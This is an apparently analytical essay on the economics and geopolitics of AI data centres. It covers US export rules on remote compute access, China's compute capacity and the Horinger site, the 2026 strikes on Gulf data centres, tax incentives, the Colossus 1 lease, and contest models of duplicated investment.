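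The rule of November 2026 aims to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the Commerce Department, now requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. For an H100 working on 8-bit numbers this comes to

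1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800

so the limit is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750. Colossus 2 has nearly 2,000 times as much compute, so the rule covers far more than frontier training runs.

The US licensing rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting an order between sites. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers a third party that rents compute to train models for a restricted company. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

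The legal basis is open to doubt. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also asked Congress for a law giving it the power to regulate such rentals. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already banned the practice, which many of the companies that built their business on it probably didn't expect.

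The rule has already had some effect. Bankers are reconsidering a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Chinese firms are looking into renting chips through local companies in the United States and Europe that have no obvious tie to China. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. A long shortage could ruin smaller developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which have no other business to support them.

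The United States and China both restrict trade in the H200, an older Nvidia chip, for opposite reasons. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell it to China under conditions. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. The Chinese government has in effect blocked the imports anyway, so that Chinese companies buy Chinese chips.

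### Chinese hubs and the Horinger site

China's main programme, East Data West Computing, dates from 2022 and directs data centres to eight national hubs, several in western and northern regions with spare land and power. The state is also building a network to pool computing capacity across public and private sites, and it has an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. RAND expects this support to help Chinese developers but calls the way the state allocates chips to companies inefficient. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that regulators have told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

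Outsiders can see much of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which makes it a useful case. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and Epoch AI dates the first AI building to June 2025, twenty months later, about the same pace as at the largest American sites. Two more buildings opened in May and August 2026, raising the site's IT power from 42 MW to the present 170 MW.

Epoch AI's November 2026 report, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put the site's compute at 7% of Colossus 2's, based on estimates at the time. The power estimate is fairly solid. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the cooling on four buildings, one of them not yet open, could support 286 MW. The substation can deliver 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW. The number of chips is harder to verify because they are not visible in satellite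 images. Epoch inferred from Huawei's sales that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B accelerators, allowing for the delay between sale and installation.

Because Huawei's chips are less efficient, a Chinese site with as much power as Colossus 2 would have only 40% of Colossus 2's compute. New buildings won't quickly change this. Epoch expects a sixth building, due in early 2028, to add 135 MW but only about 37,000 H100e. That is less compute per megawatt than the site has now, so either the newer chips will need more power or the building will have spare power.

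Huawei also can't make enough chips. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives a gap of about 99-fold in total compute, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much as Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only 11%.

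The software for Chinese chips is also often unstable and badly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so Chinese developers train on Western chips when they can. That may be changing, since DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. Nobody can tell from Horinger alone how much compute China has, partly because so much of it is in other countries.

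### How far apart the two countries are

No official count exists of either country's AI compute, and China's total is particularly hard to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent attempts. One added up every chip China could have made, bought, smuggled or rented. The other estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train their models and serve their users. Both came to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Despite this agreement, ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

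IFP's estimate is much higher, at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Nearly a quarter of that is rented abroad and about a fifth is smuggled, so more than two-fifths of the total comes from deals that the parties conceal or don't have to disclose.

| Capacity | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| China, ChinaTalk's estimate | 2.8 |
| China in 2026, IFP's estimate | 4.6 |
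| China in 2027, IFP's forecast | 8.8 |
| Five largest American sites, end of November 2026 | 4.9 |
| Colossus 2 alone | 1.5 |
| Horinger | 0.08 |

On these figures, five American sites have slightly more compute than all Chinese companies combined, including what they rent abroad. American companies are also adding compute faster. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American spenders to invest about $764 billion in 2026, against about $102 billion for China's four largest. The uncertainty about China is therefore mostly about how large the American lead is, rather than whether there is one. A count in H100e probably overstates China's capacity, because it ignores the weaker software and memory of Chinese chips.

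IFP's 2027 forecast for China includes 2.8 million H100e rented abroad, and IFP was still calling for tighter limits on such rentals when it made the forecast. If the November rule ended all of these rentals, China would have about 6 million H100e, still more than it has now. The rule might do the most harm to developers that rely on rented chips for their largest training runs.

### Britain, India and the Gulf

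Countries that can't match either power have to choose which of the three aims to pay for. Britain's action plan called for at least a twenty-fold increase in publicly controlled AI compute by 2030, mostly for researchers. It also proposed "AI Growth Zones", where private builders would get faster planning decisions and help with power. Britain's largest public machine so far, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators, each about as fast as an H100, which give it roughly 0.4% of Colossus 2's compute. Britain can decide who uses it, which helps university groups that couldn't afford to rent compute. But Britain still depends on Nvidia, and the machine is far too small to train a frontier model.

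India has gone further in separating control of computing capacity from ownership of it. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (some $1.25 billion) over five years and a target of more than 10,000 accelerators. Private companies own the chips, and the government subsidises the price of using them for Indian researchers and start-ups. To attract foreign cloud companies, the government's February 2026 budget also offered them a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres.

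The Gulf states want the income most of all, to replace oil revenue. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans to deploy up to 600,000 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators. Both projects depend on American export licences, and plans on this scale are still far from becoming working capacity. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that operators had deployed just under 5% of the GB300-generation chips in the projects it tracks, and that about 80% had only been announced.

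### The attacks of 2026

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Amazon said a drone had landed nearby, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), while Clancy and Naugle attribute the damage to debris from a drone that had been shot down. Clancy and Naugle describe the strikes in the Emirates as deliberate; Amazon confirmed the hits but not the motive. A month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as legitimate targets and threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. It didn't carry out that threat, but its statements make it more plausible that the strikes in the Emirates were deliberate.

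The damage looked limited at first, because cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones, a safe distance apart but within 100 kilometres, and a service that runs in several zones can survive the loss of one. In April the fighting disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole region went down. Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that by September Amazon had given up trying to restore access in Bahrain and in one of its three Emirati zones. Some customers lost data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

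The zones gave so little protection because one event could hit all of them. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%, or one in 3,400. Adding a 1% chance of a war that hits all three makes the risk more than thirty times as high, and a fourth zone in the same city would hardly reduce it.

Capacity in another country protected customers. Amazon had advised them to move after the first strike, and most of those in Bahrain had done so before the cloud region there failed. The war made domestic sites unavailable to Bahraini and Emirati users. A law requiring data to stay in the country would have made their position worse, unless it allowed copies abroad.

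A foreign developer that loses a site to an attack can send users' requests to another site within minutes, if it has room there, and can resume a training run from a saved copy of the model, but it can't quickly replace the accelerators. Clancy and Naugle put the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion, and a long-range drone costs very little by comparison. Companies that rely on such a site therefore need reserve capacity elsewhere, which offsets some of the savings that drew them to the Gulf. The UAE is considering spreading its large AI project across several sites and putting parts of it underground, and both measures would add to its cost.

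The attacks hit ordinary cloud data centres in a region at war, so they are weak evidence of the risk to a campus in Norway or Texas. But the guards and fences at most data centres are meant to stop intruders rather than attacks like these, and a gigawatt site is too big to hide.

### Bidding with tax exemptions

Regions within a country compete for the same data centres, usually by waiving taxes. More than 30 American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, which saves a great deal of money for a builder that replaces its chips every few years.

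Few people work in a finished data centre, so the cost per permanent job can be startling. In 2017 Iowa and the city of Waukee promised Apple about $208 million in tax relief for a data centre with 50 permanent jobs:

$208 million ÷ 50 ≈ $4.2 million per job

Apple also promised up to $100 million for local public projects. Subtracting the full amount still leaves about $2.2 million per job. An AI campus may employ more people than this site, which predates the AI boom, but it also has far more equipment to exempt from tax.

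The figure is a real cost to Iowa only if Apple would have come without the tax break, since otherwise Iowa would never have collected the tax. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment under the state's exemption wouldn't have come without it. That is a strong argument for Virginia to keep its exemption as long as other states have theirs, but a much weaker one for every state having an exemption, because builders would still need sites if all the states dropped theirs at once.

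A state can win a data centre because it overestimated the benefits, and so pay more than they are worth. Suppose a site would bring $100 million in benefits to any of four states, but none of them knows this, and they estimate the benefits at $70 million, $90 million, $110 million and $130 million. If each state bids up to its own estimate, the bidding stops just above $110 million, and the state with the highest estimate pays about $10 million more than the benefits are worth.

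States that fail to attract a data centre can also lose tax revenue. States often bid by passing a general tax exemption rather than making an offer to one builder. A state that doesn't get the site it wanted must still give the exemption to every data centre that qualifies, including those that would have come without it, and it can't be sure how many there will be. Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies to companies, reported in 2025 that Texas had raised its forecast of the cost of one year's exemptions from $130 million to $1 billion in under two years.

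Most of the money governments offer to attract data centres moves from taxpayers to builders without using up land, power or chips. Bidding wastes resources when it draws a data centre to a place with a poorer power supply, or when it leads a company to build one that would have been unprofitable at the full tax rate.

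## What counts as duplicated capacity

With so many firms and governments building at once, the world will have far more data centres than any one of them needs. That alone doesn't make the extra ones duplicates, because users may need them all. Duplicated capacity is capacity that exists only because rivals build separately, and that one builder serving the same purposes would not have built. If the rivals have K₁, K₂ and so on, and a single builder would need K*, then

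duplicated capacity = (K₁ + K₂ + …) − K*

In the earlier example, two firms each built 80 units for customers who wanted 100 in total. A single builder would have stopped at 100, so the duplicated capacity is 160 − 100 = 60 units.

Outsiders can estimate what the rivals have built, as Epoch AI does from satellite images. They can't observe K*, because the single builder doesn't exist. They would have to guess how many different models it would train, how many experiments it would run first and how much capacity it would keep spare. The comparison also has to hold the service to users fixed, because a real monopolist might raise prices and need fewer chips only because it served fewer people.

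It is more useful to define "purposes" by what users want done, at the quality and reliability they get now, than by what developers want. Every developer wants a model of its own, and if that counted as a purpose, every rival's training would be necessary by definition and nothing would be duplicated. This approach is harder to apply to governments, because they are often paying for control. A British public machine duplicates capacity in Texas if its purpose is to give researchers computing time, but not if its purpose is to let Britain decide who gets that time.

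### Busy duplicates and idle chips that duplicate nothing

Two developers that train nearly the same model on separate clusters have duplicated capacity, even if every chip in both clusters is working day and night.

Overcapacity is capacity beyond what users will buy at a price that covers its running cost, whoever built it. It can exist without duplication or idle chips. For example, a country's only operator might build for customers who never come, then keep its chips busy by selling time on them for less than the electricity costs.

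Reserve capacity is capacity that an operator keeps free for failures or peaks in demand. A sole operator might set aside one hall in ten and let researchers use it for jobs that can be stopped within seconds. The hall does useful work, but its main purpose is to provide reliability, which AI services can lack. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that Anthropic's core services were available about 99.1% of the time in spring 2026. At that rate, they would be down for almost 80 hours a year, compared with about five minutes under the industry's "gold standard" of 99.999%.

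Idle capacity is whatever isn't running at a given moment. If the sole operator's chips sit in crates because the substation is late, they are idle even while customers are waiting to use them. They aren't a reserve, because nobody can switch them on.

These categories can overlap. The 60 spare units in the example above are duplicated and idle, and they are also overcapacity if nobody would pay enough to run them. But capacity can also fall into one category and not the others, so utilisation can't measure duplication. Utilisation can be low because of a power shortage, or high even though some machines are repeating work done elsewhere.

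### Training, inference and the split of a site's hours

A finished model is a file that can be copied. Even one with a trillion parameters would fit on a portable hard drive, although training it may have occupied tens of thousands of chips for months. A second training run that produces much the same model therefore gives users little that a copy of the first wouldn't.

Inference is different because the answer to one user's question is rarely useful to another user. A chip can work on many requests at once, but the computing time it uses for one isn't available for the rest. If two rivals' busy sites each serve a million people, a single builder replacing both would need enough capacity for two million. It might need slightly less than the rivals' combined capacity, because each rival has to cover its own busiest hour and those hours may not coincide.

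Computing capacity can count as duplicated if its result can be copied, however the chips produce that result. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are technically inference, but they result in a model, which can be copied, so two firms doing this can duplicate each other's work. The same applies when a developer's engineers use its model to write training software.

The split between the two kinds of work changes the estimate of duplication considerably. Take two rivals with identical sites, and count 100 hours of computing at each. If both spend 50 hours on the same training and research and 50 on serving their own users, a single builder would do the research once and serve everyone:

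50 + 50 + 50 = 150 hours

The rivals use 200 hours, so a quarter of their capacity is duplicated. Someone who treated the whole second site as a copy of the first would have said half. For n rivals of equal size, the duplicated share is

r × s × (n − 1)/n

where r is the share of hours that goes to training and research, and s is the part of that work that is the same at every rival.

Recent estimates of r run from about a half to two-thirds. Amodei has put inference at roughly half of the industry's spending on compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its October 2026 prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of this went on serving paying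 customers and at most about 7% on free access. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, up from about 51% a year earlier.

| Training and research, share of hours | Same at every rival | Duplicated, two rivals | Duplicated, four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All of it | 25% | 38% |
| 50% | Half of it | 13% | 19% |
| 66% | All of it | 33% | 50% |
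| 66% | Half of it | 17% | 25% |

The overlap between developers' research matters as much as how they split their chips between research and customers, but outsiders can only guess at the overlap because developers keep most of their research secret. Anthropic's 66% also dates from a time of shortage. The company said customers wanted more than it could supply, so with more chips it might have given a larger share to serving them. The amount of duplication can also change whenever a developer moves chips from research to customers, even if no one builds or closes a data centre.

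### Four hard cases

Suppose two developers each train a model on 50,000 chips for three months, and users can't tell the two models apart. One training run would have been enough, so half of the 100,000 chips were duplicated capacity for those three months. If both developers then switch all their chips to serving customers and keep the chips busy, the duplication ends. Duplicated capacity therefore has to be measured over a period. It isn't necessarily wasted, since a second run has value if the first might fail.

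If one developer trains a model to design proteins and another trains a model to write software, neither run is a duplicate, because a single builder would have to train both. The two teams might still duplicate some of the preparation, such as by spending months discovering the same training method. Most frontier models fall between complete duplication and none. Claude and Grok are both general assistants, and how far they duplicate each other depends on what users would lose if one of them disappeared, which can't be measured by counting chips.

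When competing firms each keep a backup site, some of that backup capacity is duplicated. Suppose four firms each run one site and keep another in reserve, and each of the eight sites is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. A firm loses service only when both its sites are down, so at least one firm has no service about 0.04% of the time. A single builder with four working sites and one spare would run short whenever two of the five were down together, about 0.1% of the time. With two spares, this falls to about 0.002%. The single builder therefore needs six sites to be at least as reliable as the separate firms, so two of the eight are duplicated. The saving would be less certain if one storm or war could hit several sites.

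Some of Amazon's chips have had to wait for electricity. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, recounts that Business Insider reviewed internal emails in which the company's cloud division expected about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and around $3 billion worth every month after that. Amazon stored some of the racks in warehouses because the data centres didn't yet have the power to run them. Chips waiting for power are called "dark GPUs". The dollar figures cover all the deliveries, so the racks in storage are presumably worth less.

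The stored racks are idle, but they probably aren't overcapacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company had strong visibility into demand for AI capacity through 2029. He has an interest in saying so, but customers couldn't have used these racks anyway. Whether the racks are duplicated depends on why Amazon already has them. A late grid connection can leave any builder with chips it can't run, but Amazon also takes ownership of racks early in the supply chain, which helps it secure scarce hardware. A single builder, with no competing buyers, could ask Nvidia to deliver when the power was ready or send the racks to another site with spare power. The racks that Amazon took early to secure them ahead of other buyers are therefore duplicated capacity until it can switch them on.

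Chips in storage avoid wear, but they still become outdated as newer ones are released. If racks stay competitive for five years, six months in storage takes up a tenth of their useful life, or about $300 million on a $3 billion delivery. The problem may grow. Singh also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centre developers will be 32 GW short of power through 2028.

### Colossus 1

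Colossus 1 in Memphis shows how a site can change from one kind of capacity to another. Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, built it in 122 days, mainly for its Grok models. In May 2026 Anthropic leased the whole site, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company was doubling paying subscribers' five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool. The company also stopped reducing individual subscribers' limits at peak hours.

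According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, and either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The deal has since grown, and Tom's Hardware reports that by October Anthropic could owe up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

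Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios that Musk rented the site to a rival because the site had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". Axios added that renting it out would let Musk avoid a multibillion-dollar write-down before SpaceX went public. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, quotes a filing in which SpaceX called what it rents out "excess capacity", which is consistent with Rolfes's explanation.

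Bloomberg's unnamed sources blamed the hardware, saying that SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models on three linked campuses, but the connection between Colossus 1 and the other two, more than 10 miles away, was too slow. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, took this to mean that SpaceX had no surplus capacity and couldn't make the site work for Grok. Colossus 1 also had a mixture of chips, which analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, estimated at roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s. When all of them work on one training step, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. Inference requests don't depend on each other, so the mixture matters much less to Anthropic.

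Ji reports that Musk said he was comfortable with the lease because training had already moved to Colossus 2. That explains why the site was available, but not why SpaceX had no other use for it.

The hardware problems seem real, but they can't be the only explanation. Ten miles of fibre delays a signal by less than a tenth of a millisecond, so a more likely cause was the ageing network equipment that Bloomberg's sources also mentioned. SpaceX could have trained smaller models on the H100s alone. It could also have used the site to run Grok for users, as Anthropic now does with Claude, if there had been enough demand. The agreements of May 2026 already included some capacity at Colossus 2, which has uniform, modern chips.

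The most plausible account, given in Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, combines the explanations. Technical trouble made the site unsuitable for the largest training runs, and demand for Grok was weak enough that SpaceX lost little by renting the site out. Grok's monthly downloads fell by nearly 60% between January and April, but this exaggerates the decline because a controversy over sexualised images had inflated January's figure. Daily users fell only from 13.9 million to 12.2 million. Even so, a company with growing demand would be unlikely to give up the whole site. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Ji quotes, saw the lease as evidence against the idea that Grok would stay at the frontier.

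xAI reportedly used only 11% of its chips' computing power. According to Bug, this widely repeated figure compares the arithmetic the chips did with their theoretical peak. Tom's Hardware concluded that the other 89% "was going to waste", but a chip can be busy all day and still score low because it keeps waiting for data, so the figure doesn't mean that nine chips in ten were idle. Rival developers reach only about 40%. On these figures, xAI still did poorly, getting a little over a quarter as much work from each chip as its rivals did (11 ÷ 40).

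Colossus 1 was duplicated capacity while it was training Grok, to the extent that Grok resembled other companies' models. It is now leased to serve Claude's users, so it mostly no longer counts as duplicated. The duplicate training continues at Colossus 2, where SpaceX is training the next Grok.

### What renting out does to duplication

A single builder with idle chips in Memphis and frustrated users elsewhere would have used the chips to serve those users. A rental market does the same, but more slowly and only after the owner decides it can spare the chips. Renting therefore makes better use of existing capacity. Its effect on how much firms build is less clear, because it reduces the loss from building too much as well as the loss from building too little.

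Under the stocking rule, these effects can cancel out. If a firm loses 3 on each missing unit and 1 on each idle one, it builds to the 75th percentile of the demand it might face (3/4). If renting halves both losses, to 1.5 and 0.5, the firm still builds to the 75th percentile (1.5/2). If renting halves only the loss on idle units, the target rises to the 86th percentile (3/3.5), and if it halves only the loss on missing units, the target falls to the 60th (1.5/2.5).

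During a shortage, renting probably benefits owners more than tenants, which encourages building. SpaceX immediately found a tenant for an awkward site, and Google is to pay it another $920 million a month from October 2026, according to 卜, in *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*. In October SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits to its AI business. On the tenants' side, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that compute bought at short notice usually costs more per unit. Other firms might conclude from SpaceX's success that they can safely build first and find users later.

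That conclusion would be risky, because the business will last only as long as the shortage does (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic can leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their chips. If demand for Claude disappointed, Anthropic would have good reason to drop SpaceX first. SpaceX would then be looking for a new tenant when other owners probably were too.

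Even a perfect rental market would not eliminate duplicated training, because firms that rent chips to each other still use them to train their own models. To avoid duplicating training, SpaceX would have to stop training Grok and offer its users another company's model.

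## When duplication is wasteful and when it pays

If SpaceX gave up training Grok, it would save the cost of a frontier model, and users would have one fewer to choose from. Whether that would be a good trade depends on what Grok adds to the other models. Some economists think rivals' efforts mostly cancel out, while others see rivals as making separate attempts at something difficult, where more than one attempt helps.

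### Spending to win a fixed prize

In economics, a contest is a competition in which no participant gets its spending back, whether or not it wins the prize. In the standard version, n equal firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend Y can expect

V × x/(x + Y) − x

One more dollar raises its expected winnings by V × Y/(x + Y)². The firm keeps adding dollars until the last one brings in exactly a dollar:

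V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1

Equal firms spend equal amounts, so Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into the equation gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and therefore

x = V(n − 1)/n² for each firm, and V(n − 1)/n for all of them together.

Two firms competing for a $900 billion prize spend $225 billion each, or $450 billion in total. Five firms spend less each, $144 billion, but more in total, $720 billion. Each of the five would have the same chance of winning if they all spent a tenth as much, so the extra spending only raises their costs. But any firm that cut its spending alone would be less likely to win. In the two-firm case, cutting to $22.5 billion would lower a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 9%.

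The formula assumes that the prize is the same size however much the firms spend, that one winner takes all of it, and that the firms choose their spending at the same time and agree on the prize's value. It also assumes that the spending benefits nobody else. Data centres break this last assumption most obviously, because they serve users while their owners compete.

Losers usually get something too. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) analyses a race in which patents protect the winner imperfectly, so the loser can imitate the invention and still make money. Suppose that in the contest above, with two firms, the winner gets $900 billion and the loser gets $300 billion. The firms then compete only for the $600 billion difference, and together they spend $300 billion instead of $450 billion. Distillation may reduce the incentive to overspend on AI in the same way.

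The option to resell equipment can lead firms to spend more without reducing their losses. If each firm can later sell its equipment for half of what it paid, a dollar of spending costs 50 cents, and the two firms spend $900 billion instead of $450 billion. They recover half, so they still lose $450 billion. But if the resale market collapses, they lose the whole $900 billion.

### A contest model of the AI boom

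Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, presents a more detailed contest model of AI investment in *The AI investment race* (2026). In the model, firms compete over time for a few dominant positions. Their combined investment improves the technology, but most of the rewards go to the winners. Each firm counts revenue taken from a rival as a gain, although for society it is only a transfer, so firms invest more than the technology's return to society justifies.

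Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. In what he considers a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, so a third of the investment is excess. If demand is less elastic, meaning that users buy little more when prices fall, firms invest about three times the efficient amount and two-thirds is excess. Shivam reports in *BIS flags AI spending boom as growing threat to global financial stability* that the five largest hyperscalers are set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026. If the baseline ratio applied to all of that spending, the excess would be over $330 billion.

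A much simpler calculation than his shows where such ratios come from. Suppose AI services are worth 40 × √K billion dollars when firms have spent K billion on capacity, so quadrupling capacity doubles their value. The firms collect all this value and divide it in proportion to their capacity. A single builder stops at $400 billion, where spending another billion adds only a billion of value. Two rivals together spend $900 billion, because each extra billion also wins its owner a larger share of the total value.

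| Builders | Total spending ($bn) | Value of services ($bn) | Surplus ($bn) | Multiplier needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 400 | 800 | 400 | 20 |
| Two | 900 | 1,200 | 300 | 30 |
| Five | 1,296 | 1,440 | 144 | 36 |

The multiplier of 40 stands for how productive AI turns out to be. If it were 25, the single builder would still make $100 billion, but the two rivals would lose $150 billion between them. The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* quotes Rungcharoenkitkul making the same point about his own model: "The more capacity the sector builds, the higher the productivity bar it must clear". In similar modelling in the Bank's 2026 annual report, the AI sector's surplus shrinks as competition raises spending, and can turn negative in bad scenarios.

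In this calculation, rivals overbuild more when the value of computing is less elastic with respect to capacity. If value grew only with the fourth root of capacity, two rivals would build about 3.4 times the efficient amount instead of 2.25 times. Extra capacity would add little for users, but each firm would still want a larger share of the revenue.

### How the boom could end

In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the boom lasts only if AI proves productive enough to justify what firms have already built. If revenue disappoints, the damage depends largely on how firms paid for that capacity. A firm that borrows can build sooner than one that waits for its own profits, which improves its chance of becoming dominant. Competition therefore pushes firms towards debt, the financing most likely to fail later. The race to commit early makes a bust more likely, and a larger boom makes the bust deeper.

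Debt makes a bust worse because indebted firms may have to sell equipment when prices are low. Suppose a firm has $100 billion of chips and its lenders want $20 billion back. At full price it has to sell a fifth of its chips, but at half price, two-fifths. AI hardware has few uses outside AI, so the likely buyers are other AI firms, which are short of money for the same reason. Their forced sales push the price down further. A single firm in trouble may escape this, as SpaceX did when it leased out Colossus 1 during a shortage, but the whole sector can't do so at once.

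AI firms own stakes in each other and buy each other's services. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Circular relationships among AI firms* that 55.2% of the investment AI firms received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Rungcharoenkitkul found that one firm's failure can spread to others through these links, especially in a more concentrated network.

Suppose, for example, that a developer owes $30 billion to each of two cloud companies. The weaker company can absorb a loss of $20 billion and the stronger one $40 billion. If the developer fails and pays nothing, the weaker company fails too. The stronger one can absorb that first loss, but if the weaker company owes it another $15 billion, its losses reach $45 billion and it also fails. If the developer had instead owed $10 billion to each of six such companies, all six would have survived.

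### What the result depends on

The excess in Rungcharoenkitkul's model comes mainly from the assumption that a few winners take most of the rewards. A RAND report describes how this could happen: better AI leads to wider use, which pays for more investment, until followers can no longer catch up. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) suggested that AI may be less prone to such outcomes. There are good reasons to agree, since customers can switch models easily, each answer takes computing time, and Chinese developers have stayed about six months behind despite having far less compute.

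If three or four large developers last, as Amodei expects, there will be more than one prize. *The AI investment race* cites a 1996 analysis of contests with several prizes by Derek Clark and Christian Riis. In their model, five firms spend about $470 billion in total when they compete for three prizes of $300 billion each, compared with $720 billion when they compete for one prize of $900 billion. But if customers mostly pay for whichever model is best at the time, the survivors may have to compete again with every new generation of models.

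The elasticity of demand is also uncertain. Anthropic's rapid growth in early 2026 is poor evidence of it, because elasticity measures how buyers respond to a change in price, and demand for Anthropic's products grew for other reasons. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) suggests that large-scale automation could increase investment's share of the economy and shrink the consumer market, which would reduce the returns to AI innovation.

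High spending on AI could come from a wasteful contest or a reasonable bet, so the total alone doesn't show that firms are overspending. Rungcharoenkitkul points out that, measured from its low point before the boom, AI investment is on course to outgrow the canal, railway and dotcom booms after only three years. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use similar figures to calculate how large a productivity boom would match the investment. In their model, firms spend heavily because such a boom may be coming, though they risk bankruptcy if profits don't follow.

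Economists at the Bank also differ over how dangerous the boom is. In *Financing the AI boom*, published earlier in 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", although they expected firms to rely increasingly on debt. The two papers aren't quite contradictory, since a boom can be about as likely to end badly as Rungcharoenkitkul thinks without making banks fail.

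### Several attempts at something difficult

A contest model leaves out the possibility that a project may fail, which is one of the best reasons for duplication. Suppose that each project costs 18 and succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others. One success is worth 100, and a second adds nothing.

The first project adds 0.3 × 100 = 30. The second matters only if the first has failed, so it adds 0.7 × 30 = 21. The third matters only if both have failed, so it adds 0.7 × 0.7 × 30 = 14.7. The second adds more than its cost of 18 and the third adds less, so two projects are worth having. Together they bring a net gain of 51 − 36 = 15.

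Firms deciding for themselves would use a different calculation. If the entrants share the prize equally in expectation, each expects the total divided by the number of entrants:

| Projects | Chance of at least one success | Value added by the last project | Each entrant's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 51% | 21 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 65.7% | 14.7 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 76.0% | 10.3 | 19.0 |
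| 5 | 83.2% | 7.2 | 16.6 |

A fourth firm enters because it expects to earn 19, just above its cost of 18, but a fifth stays out. The four projects are worth 76 and cost 72, so the net gain is 4, down from 15 with two firms. The third and fourth firms together add only 25 in value but cost 36, and they cover the difference by taking some of what the first two would have earned.

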